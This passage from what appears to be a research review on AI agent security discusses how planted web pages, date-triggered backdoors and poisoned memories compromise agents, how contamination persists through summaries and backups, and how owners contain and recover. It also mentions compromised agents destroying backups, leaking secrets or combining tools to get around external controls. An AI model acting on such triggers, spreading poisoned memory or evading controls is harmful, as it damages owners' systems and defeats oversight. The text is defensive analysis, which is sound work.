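An agent that browses the web can't be isolated to that degree, because it needs outgoing connections to fetch pages. Once its owner allows them, a planted page can reach it and *R*<sub>T</sub> may no longer be blocked. The sandbox and the snapshot would still limit the damage.

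The hardened network's controls don't remove planted pages from the web, so an agent on the network could still read a trigger and attempt the attacker's action. Minimal permissions should stop most destructive attempts, and the backups should survive the rest. Matsuoka's model concerns damage at scale, and a network can be safe in that sense while individual agents misbehave, for example by ordering an unwanted cake.

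### Recovery after activation

Researchers have paid little attention to recovery. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, counts 452 safeguards in the literature, of which 14 correct a compromised state and two concern recovery. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes between blocking a harmful action, repairing the memory behind it, and repairing everything derived from that memory. An agent with a high block rate may therefore still be compromised.

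Neither taking down the planted page nor replacing the model removes a poisoned memory, and deleting the memory entry may not be enough. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that copies can remain in summaries, search indexes and shared stores, so the contamination can return after a cleanup that seemed to work.

The copies may also look harmless. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that when an agent rewrites a page in its own words, the result resembles any other note it has made. The paper proposes that trusted software outside the agent should record where each memory came from, and that notes based on an untrusted page should stay untrusted however the agent rewords them.

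*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for agents' memory operations, offers some evidence for this approach. It compares seven ways of cleaning a poisoned memory store. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source had the best recovery score, 0.64, while filtering for suspicious content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. The deletion method relies on the format's own record of sources, so an independent test would be useful. No automatic method could remove a malicious instruction from a legitimate memory without also losing the legitimate part, so *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review.

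Backups can restore what an agent destroys, provided the agent can't destroy them too. Chen and colleagues found that backups kept under the agent's own computer account were lost when an attack targeted them, while those under a separate account survived and restored the agent's files exactly in all eight attacks tested.

Those tests began from a backup the researchers knew was clean. A real owner has to work out when the compromise began, and the available detectors don't show this reliably. One file-integrity checker caught 52 of 55 attacks, but it also raised an alarm in all 32 sessions in which an agent legitimately changed its own files. An older backup is more likely to be clean, but restoring it discards more legitimate work.

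Restoring only part of a system can undo a repair. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a case in which a restoration brings back files from before a cleanup but keeps the agent's record of a later security scan. The agent may then treat malicious files as verified and release them. Approvals from before a restoration should therefore expire, and the owner should rescan the restored files.

Matsuoka's recovery plan has five broad steps:

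1. Revoke the agents' credentials, block outgoing connections, stop automatic forwarding and synchronisation, make shared storage read-only and isolate affected machines.
2. Preserve the external logs and record the exact version of every component.
3. Rebuild memories from records of known origin, reinstall add-ons and settings from approved versions, and replace the model if necessary.
4. Prevent the rebuilt agents from synchronising with any that may still be contaminated.
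5. Issue new credentials, verify the permission checks, test the agents on a small scale and then restore network and messaging access gradually.

The owner can take the first step before anyone knows what the trigger is or where the rule is stored. At least one backup should be offline or administered separately, and ordinary agents should not be able to shorten the time backups are kept.

### Published guidance

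Existing guidance supports much of this plan but covers recovery less fully. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which Australia's cyber security centre wrote with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends minimal permissions, isolation and logs that agents can't alter. It also recommends that organisations test their procedures for containing and recovering from a compromise, and be able to return to "known-good agent behaviours". But it doesn't explain how to rebuild a poisoned memory or protect backups from the agent.

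The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is more specific. It recommends resetting the memory of a compromised assistant, disabling the tools of a compromised agent and regularly testing restoration from backups. Its procedure for poisoned memory is to isolate the session, alert the security team, and then delete or relabel the bad entries. However, these steps happen only if a detector finds suspicious new entries. The *memorywire* results suggest that a plausible false memory could often pass that check, although those results come from different detectors.

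The Coalition also advises making forensic copies before containment, whereas Matsuoka starts by removing the agents' access. The owner can reconcile the two by revoking credentials and blocking connections immediately, then copying the memory before resetting it. The checklist in *SoK* (2026), another review of attacks on agents, likewise combines revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, freezing queued tasks, and saving the logs and memory.

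*AIR* (2026) has the agent itself contain the damage and recover after each harmful step. This could help an honest agent correct a mistake, but it is a poor choice for a compromised agent, which might skip the repair or do it badly.

### Limits of the model

The model is one author's analysis, and Matsuoka ran no new experiments. The model's conclusions depend on whether the list of routes is complete and the controls work as described.

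Its yes-or-no conditions also leave out partial failures. Suppose 1,000 compromised agents encounter their trigger and a permission check stops 99% of the resulting actions. Ten actions still succeed, so whether the check has removed *A* depends on how much damage counts as "at scale". If the failures come from a gap all the agents share, such as one unchecked tool, all 1,000 might get through.

Some trigger conditions may be impossible to block in practice. The backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* responded to a year, and a date can reach every agent without a planted page or a message. If the trigger is a date, filtering content would leave *R*<sub>T</sub> in place, and the company would have to rely on the core conditions or on keeping the rule from spreading.

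Recovery also helps less against theft than against deletion, because a backup can't make a leaked document secret again. Matsuoka treats leaks separately. A leak requires access to a secret, a trigger, authority to act, an outgoing channel and someone able to receive the data. A company that fears theft should therefore not give any agent both access to secrets and unrestricted outgoing connections.

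All the guarantees require enforcement outside the model, and every tool, connection and background process has to pass through the same check. Written warnings are no substitute, since even the most specific one in the AgentWorm tests reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. In the tests where Anthropic's models compromised real organisations, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding had left the connection open.

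External enforcement makes agents less useful. CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted data from controlling an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard benchmark with its security guarantee in place. Matsuoka proposes testing the model by making one external control absolute, such as a complete block on outgoing connections, and checking whether capable agents can get around it by combining their other tools. If the agents caused damage at scale while the control held, the model would be wrong.
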